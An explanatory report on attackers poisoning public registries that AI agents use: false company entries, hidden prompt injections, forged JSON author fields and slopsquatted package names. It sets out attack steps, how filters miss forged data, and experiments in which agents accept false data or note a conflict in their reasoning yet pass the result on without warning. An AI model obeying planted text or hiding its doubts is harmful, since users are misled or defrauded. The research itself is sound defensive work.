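# Poisoning of public registries that AI agents rely on

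## Public registries and how AI agents use them

A public registry is a collection of entries that people and programs consult as a reference, such as a company register, an encyclopedia, an address file or an index from which programmers install software. Some are very large. The UK company register held 5.48 million companies in March 2026, and users accessed it 14.6 billion times over the previous year, according to the *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) of Companies House, the government agency that runs the register. Wikidata, the open database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia, had about 119 million entries and some 24,000 volunteer editors a month in October 2025, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025).

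At that volume, most of the readers are presumably programs, and some are now AI agents. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search, install software, fill in forms or make payments. When an agent looks up an entry, it often acts on what it finds without a person reading the entry first.

Most registries depend on outsiders to write their entries, and an attacker can be one of them. A planted entry is text, data or code that an attacker puts into a registry to influence whoever reads or installs it. Poisoning means planting entries to make a system that relies on the registry give wrong answers or take harmful actions. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, its owner's accounts or the machine it runs on.

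### Who writes, who checks and who copies

Software registries are among the most open public registries. A package index, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, holds ready-made software, called packages, that programmers install by name. npm describes its registry as a free public service for anyone who wants to publish an open-source package. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a registry of AI agents, contrasts npm and PyPI, which accept packages after light checks, with CRAN, the index for the statistical language R, where reviewers examine submissions by hand. Much of the checking on PyPI happens after publication. According to PyPI's *Reporting a security issue*, users who find malware log in and report it from the project's page.

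The table compares package indexes with five other kinds of registry. The rows on maps, domains and shops describe only the usual arrangement, because each covers many operators with their own rules.

| Registry | Who may write | Who checks an entry | Who copies the data onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package index (PyPI, npm) | Anyone with an account | The operator, lightly, before publication; users afterwards | Mirror sites and companies' internal caches |
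| Encyclopedia (Wikipedia, Wikidata) | Almost anyone | Volunteer editors, mostly after publication | Search engines and AI companies |
| Company register (UK) | Founders, officers and the agents who file for them | The registrar, before and after publication | Data vendors and company-information sites |
| Address or map database | Public authorities for official files; volunteers for open maps | The authority, or other volunteers | Navigation and delivery services |
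| Domain records | Whoever holds the domain name | The registrar, mainly for contact details | Lookup services that store recent answers |
| Product catalogue | Sellers, and customers through reviews | The shop or marketplace | Price-comparison sites and shopping assistants |

The last column matters because a downstream copy, meaning registry data held by another service, may keep a planted entry after the registry has removed it. Registries encourage copying, for good reasons. Companies House offers free bulk files of company data, along with interfaces that let software query the register (*About our services*). Wikimedia Enterprise (2026), which supplies Wikipedia data to businesses, lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its partners. Wikidata is now also available as a database built for language models, in which each statement becomes a list of numbers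 that captures its meaning.

A copy of a registry is only as current as its last refresh. Pautsch and colleagues want any future registry of agents to send withdrawals to its mirrors quickly, which suggests that prompt updates can't be taken for granted. Readers may also not realize they are using a copy. Companies In The UK, a private site with company records, has a help page explaining that it is not the official register.

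### Three meanings of "authoritative"

People call a registry authoritative when the law makes it the official record, when everyone uses it, or when somebody has checked that its contents are true. A registry can easily have one of these properties without the others.

The UK company register is official by statute, and banks and credit reference agencies rely on it daily. For most of its history, it did little more than record what companies filed. Companies House's *Follow companies for free*, which predates the present law, carries a disclaimer that staff check whether documents are complete and signed but have no statutory power to verify the information in them. Since March 2024, the agency has had the power to query or reject filings and remove false information, and the law has required the registrar to promote the accuracy of the register. The agency's annual report still describes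 authoritative data as an "ambition". Under its modest definition, the register should make clear what the agency knows, what it is checking and where it has concerns.

Identity checks only partly close the gap. According to Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026), they became mandatory for new directors on 18 November 2025, and existing directors had a year to comply. A check establishes who is behind a company, but not whether the company trades from the address on file or trades at all. In March 2026 the agency found that criminals had paid people in a Northern Irish community for their personal details and used the details to set up fraudulent companies. Some further reforms will not arrive until 2027, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Companies House reform* (2026). The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, has announced a study,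 *Reforms to Companies House*, which will examine whether the changes have made the register more reliable.

A package index has much narrower authority, since it only settles who controls a name. PyPI's *Name Retention* covers the case of a developer whose project becomes well known outside the index while a stranger already holds the same name on it. The stranger keeps the name, even if their own project is obscure. There are exceptions for malware, for empty packages that only occupy a name and for trademark claims, but the maintainers decline to arbitrate between two active projects. So when a programmer installs a package by name, PyPI guarantees that the code came from whoever controls that name, but not that this is the person the programmer had in mind.

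Wikipedia may be the most widely used public registry, though it has no legal standing and no gatekeeper. The number of volunteers who have checked an article's text ranges from many on busy articles to perhaps none on neglected ones.

### How an entry reaches an agent

An agent may find a registry entry through search. It sends a query, and a search engine or a retrieval system (software that finds the stored passages closest in meaning to the query) returns the few results that rank highest. The agent doesn't choose the sources, so a registry entry can appear next to a blog post.

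Direct lookup is more deliberate because the agent calls a tool that queries a particular registry. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside data. data.gouv.fr's *Intelligence artificielle* documents the French government open-data portal's own MCP server, which has no access restrictions. data.public.lu's *Luxembourg MCP* describes a server with 21 read-only tools covering addresses, map data and much else. There is also a commercial market. Sornio (2025), in *Worldbox Launches AWS MCP Server to Transform Business Data Access with AI*, announced a service that lets agents consult records on more than 350 million companies for tasks such as vetting new customers.

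An agent can install a package by name without reading its registry entry. The agent issues a command containing the package's name, the index sends back the code, and the computer runs it, either during installation or when another program first loads the package.

A single task can involve more than one registry. *Companies House MCP* is an unofficial tool that lets an AI assistant search the UK company register and read companies' officers, owners and filings. The recommended command for starting it fetches the tool by name from npm, a package index, and runs it, so an agent that uses this command relies on npm before it consults the company register.

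### Why instructions and data arrive together

Anything an agent reads through search or lookup enters the same input as its instructions. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) divides a model's input into a prompt, which the system's designer wrote and trusts, and data, which comes from outside. In its example, the prompt is a request for a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and the data is the candidate's CV. If the CV contains an instruction to ignore the prompt and name this candidate the best fit, the model may follow it.

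In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent reads as data, and the agent then obeys it. Greshake (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave an early account of the technique and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chatbot, among other systems. The attacker had no direct contact with these systems and only placed text where they were likely to retrieve it.

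Older technologies also mixed commands with data, and engineers fixed some of them. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle of the right pitch could control the switch. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes how a new standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel, after which whistling had no effect. Databases are vulnerable to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by passing the text separately from the command, so that the database never executes the text.

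A language model receives instructions and data in one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that for this reason developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. Developers can mark which passages are data and train a model to prioritize its designer's instructions. These measures make attacks harder, but the underlying technology still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C advises limiting what a deceived system can do.

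### What an attacker can plant

A planted entry can carry a false fact, a hidden instruction or executable code.

A false fact is a wrong statement in an ordinary field, such as a false address in a company register or a false date in an encyclopedia. It can mislead an agent even when the agent works as designed and treats the statement as data rather than instructions. A filter that looks for suspicious commands will miss a false fact because it contains no commands.

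A hidden instruction is text addressed to the model, such as a sentence in a product description telling any AI assistant to recommend that product. It can go wherever a registry accepts free text, and the text around it may be accurate.

Executable code, usually from a package index, runs on the agent's machine. The model's susceptibility to persuasion matters only until the code is installed. After that, the code runs with whatever permissions the agent's account has, regardless of how the model evaluates it.

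### From planting to harm in five steps

Suppose a small restaurant group lets an agent pay its invoices. An invoice for £8,400 arrives from Harlow Mill Flour Ltd, a new supplier. The agent has been told to look up any new supplier in the company register, confirm that its name and address match the invoice, and then pay. The invoice is from a fraudster who has registered a company with a name similar to a real miller's and filed the miller's address as its own.

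The fraud depends first on **insertion**: the attacker has to get the entry into the registry. Companies House can refuse the application, and in the year to March 2026 it stopped 9,556 of them, while 815,280 new companies went onto the register. (Screening, and the price of getting past it, differ a great deal from one registry to another.)

**Survival** means that the entry is still there when the agent looks. In 2024 Companies House investigated a batch of cloned restaurant companies and removed 965 companies and 2,895 fraudulent appointments, according to its *Then and now* (2025). Those entries had all passed insertion and stayed on the public record until Companies House took them down. According to MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, hidden instructions can also stay in a system for a long time and affect several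 users and AI tools.

The attack then requires **exposure**, which means that a search or lookup returns the planted entry to the agent. This is easy for Harlow Mill's attacker, because the invoice carries the false company's registration number and the agent looks up that number. Search is harder to exploit. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) points out that a retrieval system passes on only the few items most similar to the user's query, so a malicious passage written without regard to likely queries will rarely surface. The paper's attack text opens with a passage written only to match the query, followed by the instruction itself.

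**Acceptance** occurs when the agent treats the entry as reliable. It finds that the name and address match the invoice and considers the supplier confirmed. An agent might stop at this stage if it noticed that the company was three weeks old, or if it phoned the miller on a number from another source. Experimenters can measure how often agents stop.

The last step is **action**, which here means making the payment. If the owner has to approve any payment above £1,000, the agent's mistake puts a wrong line in a report but doesn't send any money.

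A hidden instruction goes through the same steps, except that the agent accepts it by obeying it. With a malicious package, exposure happens when the agent's install command resolves to the attacker's package, acceptance when the agent decides to go ahead, and action when the package's code runs.

Since an attack has to clear every step, its chance of success is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

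P(harm) = P(insertion) × P(survival) × P(exposure) × P(acceptance) × P(action)

With invented values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.5, the result is 0.009, or 0.9 per cent. An experimenter who pastes the planted text straight into the agent's input sets the first three values to 1, and would report a success rate of 40 per cent for the same attack on the same agent. Both figures are correct, but the first covers the whole attack and the second covers only what happens once the text is in the agent's input. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* instead studies how to get a passage retrieved, and leaves the effect of the instruction to other research.

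A low product can still lead to many harmful actions, because an attacker can write one entry that many agents read. Once the entry in this calculation is in place and has survived, each agent that runs a relevant search has a 2 per cent chance of taking a harmful action. A thousand such agents would take about twenty harmful actions.

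## How agents treat data that looks official

The Harlow Mill calculation used an invented probability of 0.8 for acceptance. Several experiments, most from 2026, measured acceptance by giving agents false data and recording what the agents did with it. The rates range from zero to 100 per cent, depending mainly on how plausible the false entry is, how the user words the request and whether the agent has a second source to check it against.

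### How often agents believe a false entry

*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) reported the highest rates. Agents in the study used a tool to query a knowledge graph (a database of entries and the links between them) that described a large body of software in about 42 million entries. The researchers added three entries for a chain of functions, including a nonexistent one that supposedly cleaned users' input before it reached a database. Before the change, an agent that queried the graph found nothing and answered that it couldn't confirm any protection against SQL injection.

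The researchers then gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a tool that returned the false entries, and asked each model 30 times whether the software had this protection. One trial timed out, and in the other 269 the model concluded that the software had it. Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers came with caveats, and a stricter count would lower that model's rate to 80 per cent. The models also accepted a false entry for a newer version of a software package in all 270 trials.

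Acceptance was much lower in some other conditions. When the researchers asked three of the models for a general analysis of the code's security instead of a yes or no, the models accepted the false claim in 3, 7 and 55 per cent of trials. No model accepted an entry for a function called "hack_sanitize_v2", and entries with a sensible name but a warning sign, such as the wrong file type, succeeded in 15 to 32 per cent of trials. Acceptance reached 100 per cent when the entry followed the graph's naming conventions and referred to OWASP, a well-known security organization.

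The models also rejected most entries that recommended plainly insecure code, because they recognized it as bad practice. They judged the content by its plausibility rather than its source. This is a problem for registries, because a false address, date or version number looks just like a true one.

For one model, GPT-5.1, it mattered how the data arrived. The model accepted the false record as true in none of 30 trials when the researchers pasted it into the user's message, and in all 30 when the tool returned it. Tests that paste planted text into the input can therefore understate how often agents accept such text from a tool.

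The attacker in this study needed permission to write to an internal database. Public registries let outsiders write to them by design, but Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues didn't test one. They also didn't compare the agents with people, and a security analyst might have believed the same entries.

Web search produced somewhat lower rates. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 418 factual questions with a search tool, and rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer. In one example, the results named the former German chancellor Olaf Scholz as the current one. The models repeated plausible wrong answers like this one 68.0 per cent of the time on average, and unrelated ones, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, 12.6 per cent of the time.

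An agent searches because it may lack the answer, so repeating a false result doesn't always show gullibility. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that a model answered correctly without searching. When given plausible false results, the models switched to the false answer in 56.4 per cent of those cases. Without searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the doctored results. The design is limited because further searches presumably returned the same false answer, whereas a single planted entry would usually compete with accurate pages.

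Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested agents built on gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download. The company's researchers gave the agents 641 difficult research questions and wrote false documents for them. When the researchers inserted a false document directly into the search results, the agents gave the attacker's answer to about 80 per cent of the questions. They also made fewer searches than usual and reported more confidence in their answers.

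The researchers then mixed the false documents into a collection of more than 100,000 genuine ones and let the agents search for themselves. The larger model now gave the attacker's answer to 22.9 per cent of the questions. With less specific false documents, each supporting a single fact from the question, it did so for 18.5 per cent.

Most of the drop from 80 to 22.9 per cent probably occurred because the false document surfaced less often. If acceptance stayed near 80 per cent, the document surfaced for roughly 29 per cent of the questions. The questions were also unusually hard. Even without false documents, the larger model answered only 21.9 per cent of them correctly, so it rarely had prior knowledge that could contradict what it read.

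### Doubts that don't stop the agent

Accepting suspicious data would matter less if agents warned their users about it. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, measured how often agents give such warnings in scientific research. They copied real datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and altered the copies to support a false conclusion. The hiring dataset, for example, ended in 2021, so they added rows from invented later studies that showed a new trend. They gave each copy a misleading description and uploaded the copies to four data-sharing platforms, including GitHub and Kaggle, as private files that only the test agents could find.

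Three agents then received research questions that didn't mention any dataset: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Across 450 runs, the agents downloaded the false dataset in 84 per cent and reported its findings without any caveat in 49.56 per cent. They flagged a problem in 27 runs (6.0 per cent), attributing it to honest error in 23 and suspecting manipulation in four.

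Some agents presented the false data more favorably than its own description did. One wrote that the dataset came from a pre-registered study, meaning the scientists had published their plan in advance, although nothing in the files suggested this. Others criticized the genuine dataset's methods, as the false description had done.

All five topics are socially contested, and all the data came in tables, so the results may not apply to physics or medicine. A language model also scored the runs, though its labels agreed well with a human's on a sample of 45.

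Agents sometimes notice a problem with a result but pass it on without warning the user. Yang and colleagues gave models false results from search and from a calculation tool. When the models passed on a false result, they warned the user in only 4.2 per cent of runs. In such runs with search, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8 per cent of the available summaries of its reasoning, but none of the corresponding answers contained a warning.

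*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between judgment and action. The researchers wrote 196 false notices that asked for payments, passwords or schedule changes, and had five models rate the credibility of each from 1 to 7. The user then asked the model to act on the notice with simulated tools. Even when the models had rated a notice 3 or lower, they carried out the harmful action in 27 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Without the rating step, the rate of harmful actions was 15 percentage points higher on average, so asking about credibility made the models more careful.

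These notices were messages rather than registry entries, and the user's direct request made the models more likely to act. An agent is in much the same position if it has standing instructions to pay any supplier it can confirm.

### Forged labels

An attacker can also forge the information that an agent uses to decide whom to believe, such as an author's name. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this agent data injection. Unlike a hidden instruction, the forged text contains no commands. The agent keeps doing what the user asked, but relies on a false author name, button label or record of its own earlier steps.

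The attack exploits the way tools format data. Many tools use JSON, in which quotation marks and brackets show where each field begins and ends. Suppose a website returns each comment as an author field, which the site fills in, and a text field, which the commenter writes. An attacker posts a comment whose text includes brackets, quotation marks and a second author field naming the project's maintainer. Ordinary software treats all of this as the text of one comment, but a language model may interpret it as two comments, the second by the maintainer.

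The imitation doesn't have to be exact, because models interpret punctuation loosely. Programmers usually defend against such tricks by escaping special characters, which means adding a mark to each one so that software treats it as plain text. The attack still worked on GPT-5.2 in 41.8 per cent of cases with escaped quotation marks, and in 38.8 per cent when dollar signs replaced them.

Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on 157 cases, with tasks such as naming the author of the first comment. The attack succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3 per cent of cases on JSON data. On web pages, its success rate ranged from 33.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100 per cent for the two GPT models.

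Commercial products were vulnerable too. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all mistook an attacker's command in a GitHub comment for a maintainer's fix, and a fake button in a product review could make browser agents buy something. The coding agents asked the user for approval before running the command, but wrongly told the user that the fix came from the maintainer. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack on web pages because it gives page elements random codes that an attacker can't predict. When the researchers added random codes to JSON field names, the success rate of attacks on that data fell to 3 per cent or less.

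### Why filters and reputations miss false facts

Choi and colleagues also compared forged data with planted commands, using a GPT-5.2 agent that handled simulated email, banking and travel bookings. Forged data succeeded in 49.1 per cent of 108 attacks, while planted commands succeeded in 0.2 per cent of 935. Developers have trained models to ignore planted commands, and the training evidently works, but it doesn't teach models to question data.

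Filters also missed false data. Llama Prompt Guard 2, which scans incoming text for signs of planted commands, caught 326 of the 935 commands but none of the 108 data attacks. A forged author name looks like any other author name, and a false address in a company register doesn't need any unusual punctuation.

A different kind of filter, AlignmentCheck, checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. It let 94 of the 108 attacks through because the actions did fit. In the Harlow Mill case, the owner wants the agent to pay suppliers whose details match the register, and the agent does so. A filter could catch the fraud only if it had information that cast doubt on the register. Designs that separate data from commands did better, but the only one that stopped every attack cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86.5 to 36.5 per cent.

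AI models may not give more weight to reputable sources, even when told to consider where information comes from. Yang and colleagues labelled false search results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X, and told six models to take the labels into account. The models repeated the false answer in 71 to 72 per cent of runs whichever label it carried, compared with 75 per cent without a label. However, *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that the authority of the institution named in a false document does affect whether research agents adopt its conclusion.

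Even an agent that weighed registries' reputations perfectly would learn little from them about a particular entry, because a registry's reputation reflects its typical entry and an attacker can choose which entry the agent looks up. Suppose that one company in 1,000 on a register is fraudulent, and that an agent looks up each new supplier that sends an invoice. If fraudulent companies send 5 per cent of those invoices, 5 per cent of the agent's lookups will return a fraudulent company, which is fifty times the register's average.

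### What makes agents harder to deceive

Results vary widely by model. In the study of research datasets, Gemini reported the false findings without a caveat in 62.0 per cent of runs, Claude in 55.3 per cent and Codex in 31.3 per cent. With false search results, the rates ranged from 83.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano to 41.1 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Stronger models do somewhat better. Yang and colleagues gave some of their search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, which repeated the false answer about half the time. On questions these models could answer without searching, false results changed 33 to 40 per cent of their answers, compared with 56.4 per cent for the main group. AI companies have since released more capable models, which none of these experiments included. Extra training on the problem has helped little so far. The most consistent method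 the researchers tried lowered adoption of false answers by at most 4.7 percentage points.

General warnings have a mixed record. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues instructed models to verify every tool response, but the models acknowledged the instruction and then accepted the false record. In the experiment with false notices, a warning cut harmful actions by Gemini 3.6 Flash from 29 to 7 per cent, but it also cut the share of genuine requests that the model carried out from 89 to 48 per cent.

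Specific checks were more effective. Gyevnár and colleagues repeated their experiment with a short research prompt, then added the persona of a rigorous and critical scientist, and then added five checks to the persona. The agent had to look for papers that cite the dataset, examine download counts and other signs of use, search for statistical oddities, compare related datasets and consider whether someone had manipulated the data. The table gives the results for 150 runs in each condition.

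| Instructions to the agent | Flagged the false dataset | Used it in the analysis | Repeated its false results, with or without caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short research prompt | 8.0% | 86.0% | 77.3% |
| Prompt and critical persona | 30.7% | 80.7% | 55.3% |
| Prompt, persona and five checks | 77.3% | 40.0% | 8.7% |

With all five checks in place, no agent repeated the false results without a caveat. The checks also led agents to reject genuine datasets in three cases. Inconsistency with related datasets was the best predictor of a high-risk verdict. Download counts are a weaker safeguard, because an attacker can easily inflate them.

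A second source can help even when the agent has no reason to be suspicious. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave three models another tool that searched the software's source code and found no trace of the invented function. Acceptance of the function fell from 100 per cent to between 0 and 25 per cent, and the models usually pointed out the contradiction. The test was small, with ten trials per model, and the conflict between the sources was very clear. The second source must also be independent of the first, because an agent that checked Harlow Mill against a downstream copy of the company register would find the same false address.

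### How common planted instructions are on the web

These experiments measure how agents respond to an attack, but not how often attackers try one. In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google researchers looked for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. They searched for phrases such as "if you are an AI", used the Gemini model to judge which matches seemed out of place, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches came from harmless material about prompt injection.

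The genuine cases included pranks, requests for better summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these were mostly crude and seemed to be the work of individuals experimenting. Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the increase may amount to very few pages.

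*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages that found 12,075 verified injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They came from only 285 hosts. Injections also seem rare in HTTP headers, the technical information a website sends with a page. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, reported 30 attempts in a security company's scan of 217 million web responses.

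Some attackers are clearly after money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a page, found by the security company Forcepoint, with complete instructions for an AI agent to make a PayPal payment. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that another security company, Zscaler, found hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

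Counts of planted instructions don't show whether any agent read or obeyed them. The rate of one page in 124,000 isn't the chance that an agent will encounter one, because agents don't choose pages at random and attackers can write for likely searches. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. The biggest gap is that these scans look for text addressed to AI systems, such as an instruction to recommend a shop. They will miss a company record with a false address, so they can't be used to estimate how many false facts public registries contain.

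## Package names that nobody has registered

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and anyone may register a free name in a package index. For an attacker, this is easier than the usual approach of planting an entry that has to compete with genuine ones for an agent's attention. Registering such a name so that whoever follows the model's advice installs the attacker's code is called slopsquatting. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the word in April 2025. It combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", an older attack that relies on spelling mistakes.

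### From an invented name to running code

The attack begins with an ordinary request. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas describes how a colleague at the security company Aikido asked a model to connect a JavaScript project to a database called OrientDB. Models predict likely text, which can include names of packages that don't exist. Few people use OrientDB with JavaScript, and no package was obviously right for the job, so the model made up some package names.

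At this stage the mistake does little harm. The agent runs an install command and gets an error message because the index has no package of that name.

An attacker can ask the same model the same questions, collect the package names in its answers, and check which are missing from the index. The attacker then publishes malicious code under a missing name.

The next time a model gives an agent that name, the install succeeds instead of returning an error that would have exposed the mistake, and the attacker's code runs with the agent's permissions. Getting agents to see a planted entry is often the attacker's hardest step, but here it doesn't depend on search rankings because the model itself supplies the package's name.

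### Typosquatting and dependency confusion

Slopsquatting resembles two older attacks on package names. One is typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a name one or two characters away from a popular package's name and waits for someone to make that typo. Durnas gives the example of crossenv, which an attacker published on npm in 2017 to catch people looking for cross-env. npm now rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones.

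Dependency confusion exploits the way installation tools choose packages, rather than a user's typing mistakes. Many companies keep packages written for their own use in a private index. If an outsider learns the name of one and publishes a package under the same name on a public index, the tool may install the public package without warning. The security researcher Alex Birsan described this attack in 2021.

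Unlike both older attacks, slopsquatting doesn't need a genuine package to imitate, because the model may recommend a package that has no genuine counterpart. A rule against similar names can't catch an invented name that resembles nothing in the index.

### How often models invent package names

The usual baseline comes from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The rest were tasks that a model wrote from descriptions of popular packages.

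Code doesn't always show which packages it needs, so the researchers collected any install commands in the output and asked each model for two lists of packages, one for the code it had written and one for the original task. They compared the names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

Of 2.23 million package mentions, 440,445 referred to packages that didn't exist, using 205,474 different names. The commercial models, which were all versions of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, invented 5.2 per cent of the packages they mentioned, compared with 21.7 per cent for models that anyone can download. These rates are minimums, because an invented name that someone had already registered counted as real.

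An attacker can exploit an invented package name only if the model repeats it. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name reappeared all ten times for 43 per cent of the prompts and never reappeared for 39 per cent. They also found that 81 per cent of the invented names were each produced by only one of the models tested.

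Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026. The November 2026 version of the paper covers 199,840 answers and reports that 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of package mentions were invented, close to the rate for the commercial models in the earlier study. DeepSeek V3.2, which anyone can download, did about as well as its commercial rivals.

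| Model | Invented share of package mentions, earlier versions of the paper | Invented share of package mentions, November 2026 version | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.62% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.41% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.89% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.10% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

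GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it refused or gave no usable code for 31.5 per cent of the prompts.

The earlier versions gave higher rates because they counted some real packages as invented. Their package lists dated from 2025 and lacked anything published between then and the experiment. A bigger problem was that many Python packages have two names. Programmers install scikit-learn, for example, but load it in their code as sklearn. The earlier versions counted many of these loading names as invented by the model, although the code was correct. They also included names that no registry would accept.

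For the November version, Churilov checked each remaining name against the live registries, using two methods on two occasions at least 12 hours apart. The count of Claude Haiku 4.5's mentions of invented packages fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions removed, 189 were names that code uses to load real packages.

All five models invented the same 104 names, down from 127 in the earlier versions. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of every model in the test. These names make up less than 5 per cent of the 2,282 different invented names but 42 per cent of all mentions of invented names. Churilov suggests that the models learned them from the same tutorials and posts, which often refer to a package by an informal name. If so, a single AI company can't remove the problem by retraining its own model.

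Outsiders can't register some of these names. Four are in a part of npm that belongs to the makers of Ember, a tool for building websites, and PyPI refuses some others. PyPI's security team and the security company Socket reviewed the earlier list of 127 names and found 53 that an outsider could have registered. Slopsquatting also overlaps with typosquatting more than the definitions suggest, since 54 of the 104 names are one character away from a real package's name.

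The low rates apply to leading models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7 per cent of the Python packages they named. One small Qwen model invented nearly half the packages it named across the whole test.

How often models invent packages also depends on the task. Hillah and colleagues gave six models 189 programming tasks from a benchmark of realistic use and found almost no invented packages once they had allowed for loading names. They call slopsquatting a "tail-risk problem", meaning that it arises in unusual cases. In Churilov's tests, invention rates were 2.3 to 3.1 per cent for Stack Overflow questions and 4.8 to 5.4 per cent for tasks written from package descriptions. An agent will probably invent few packages in routine work and more when it works with obscure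 or very new software.

### How many invented names get registered

An invented name becomes dangerous only when somebody registers it. In November 2026, about six months after the experiment, Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1 per cent) had since appeared on PyPI or npm. One had carried malware, which npm had removed. Two were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a reservation of the name. The other 22 contained files that Churilov didn't inspect. Some may be attacks, but others may be reservations by researchers or legitimate projects whose developers happened to choose the same name.

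An accident let Churilov test whether publishing invented names encourages attackers. The list of names common to all five models went online by mistake on 30 April 2026, a day after PyPI and Socket received it in confidence, and stayed public until 7 November. During that time people registered one of the 104 published names (one of the empty packages) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names, about 1 per cent of each group.

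The main planned comparison was between published names and similar unpublished names that four of the five models had invented. People registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones, so publication had no detectable effect. However, a test of this size could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1 per cent to about 10.5 per cent. Perhaps few attackers saw the list, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads. Outsiders may also have been unable to register many of the published names, which would have kept the registration rate low however many attackers read the list.

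Churilov also found that at least 23 of the package names the models suggested had been used for malware before the experiment. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced each malicious package with a harmless placeholder, and ten were on PyPI, which had removed the packages. An agent that followed the same advice while the malware was online would have installed it.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the threat. Suppose that 4 per cent of package mentions refer to invented names, and that models mention the invented names that were later registered as often as the other invented names. Then about one mention in 2,300 refers to an invented name that somebody registered within six months, and about one in 57,000 refers to the one name known to have carried malware. The rate for malicious packages would lie between the two, depending on what the 22 uninspected packages contain. It could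 be higher if attackers pick names that models repeat often, and lower if registries remove malware quickly.

Either rate is a small risk for a single developer, but across millions of installations by coding agents, even the lower rate would produce regular infections unless the agents catch the mistake before installing anything.

### Agents that can look a name up

Churilov tested models that answered from memory, and left open whether agents with search tools would do better. An agent that can query the index may notice that a package is missing and choose another one.

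*Slopsquatting*, Park's study for the security company Trend Micro, compared coding agents with models that had no tools. Park took the ten web-development tasks on which models had invented the most package names and ran them by hand through three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The agents invented about half as many names as the models without tools. Cursor invented even fewer after Park gave it tools for searching the web and reading current documentation, but it still made up an occasional name. Ten tasks are a small sample, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

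Smaller models also invent fewer package names when they can draw on retrieved material. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* reports that their average hallucination rate for Python fell from 24.7 to 11.5 per cent.

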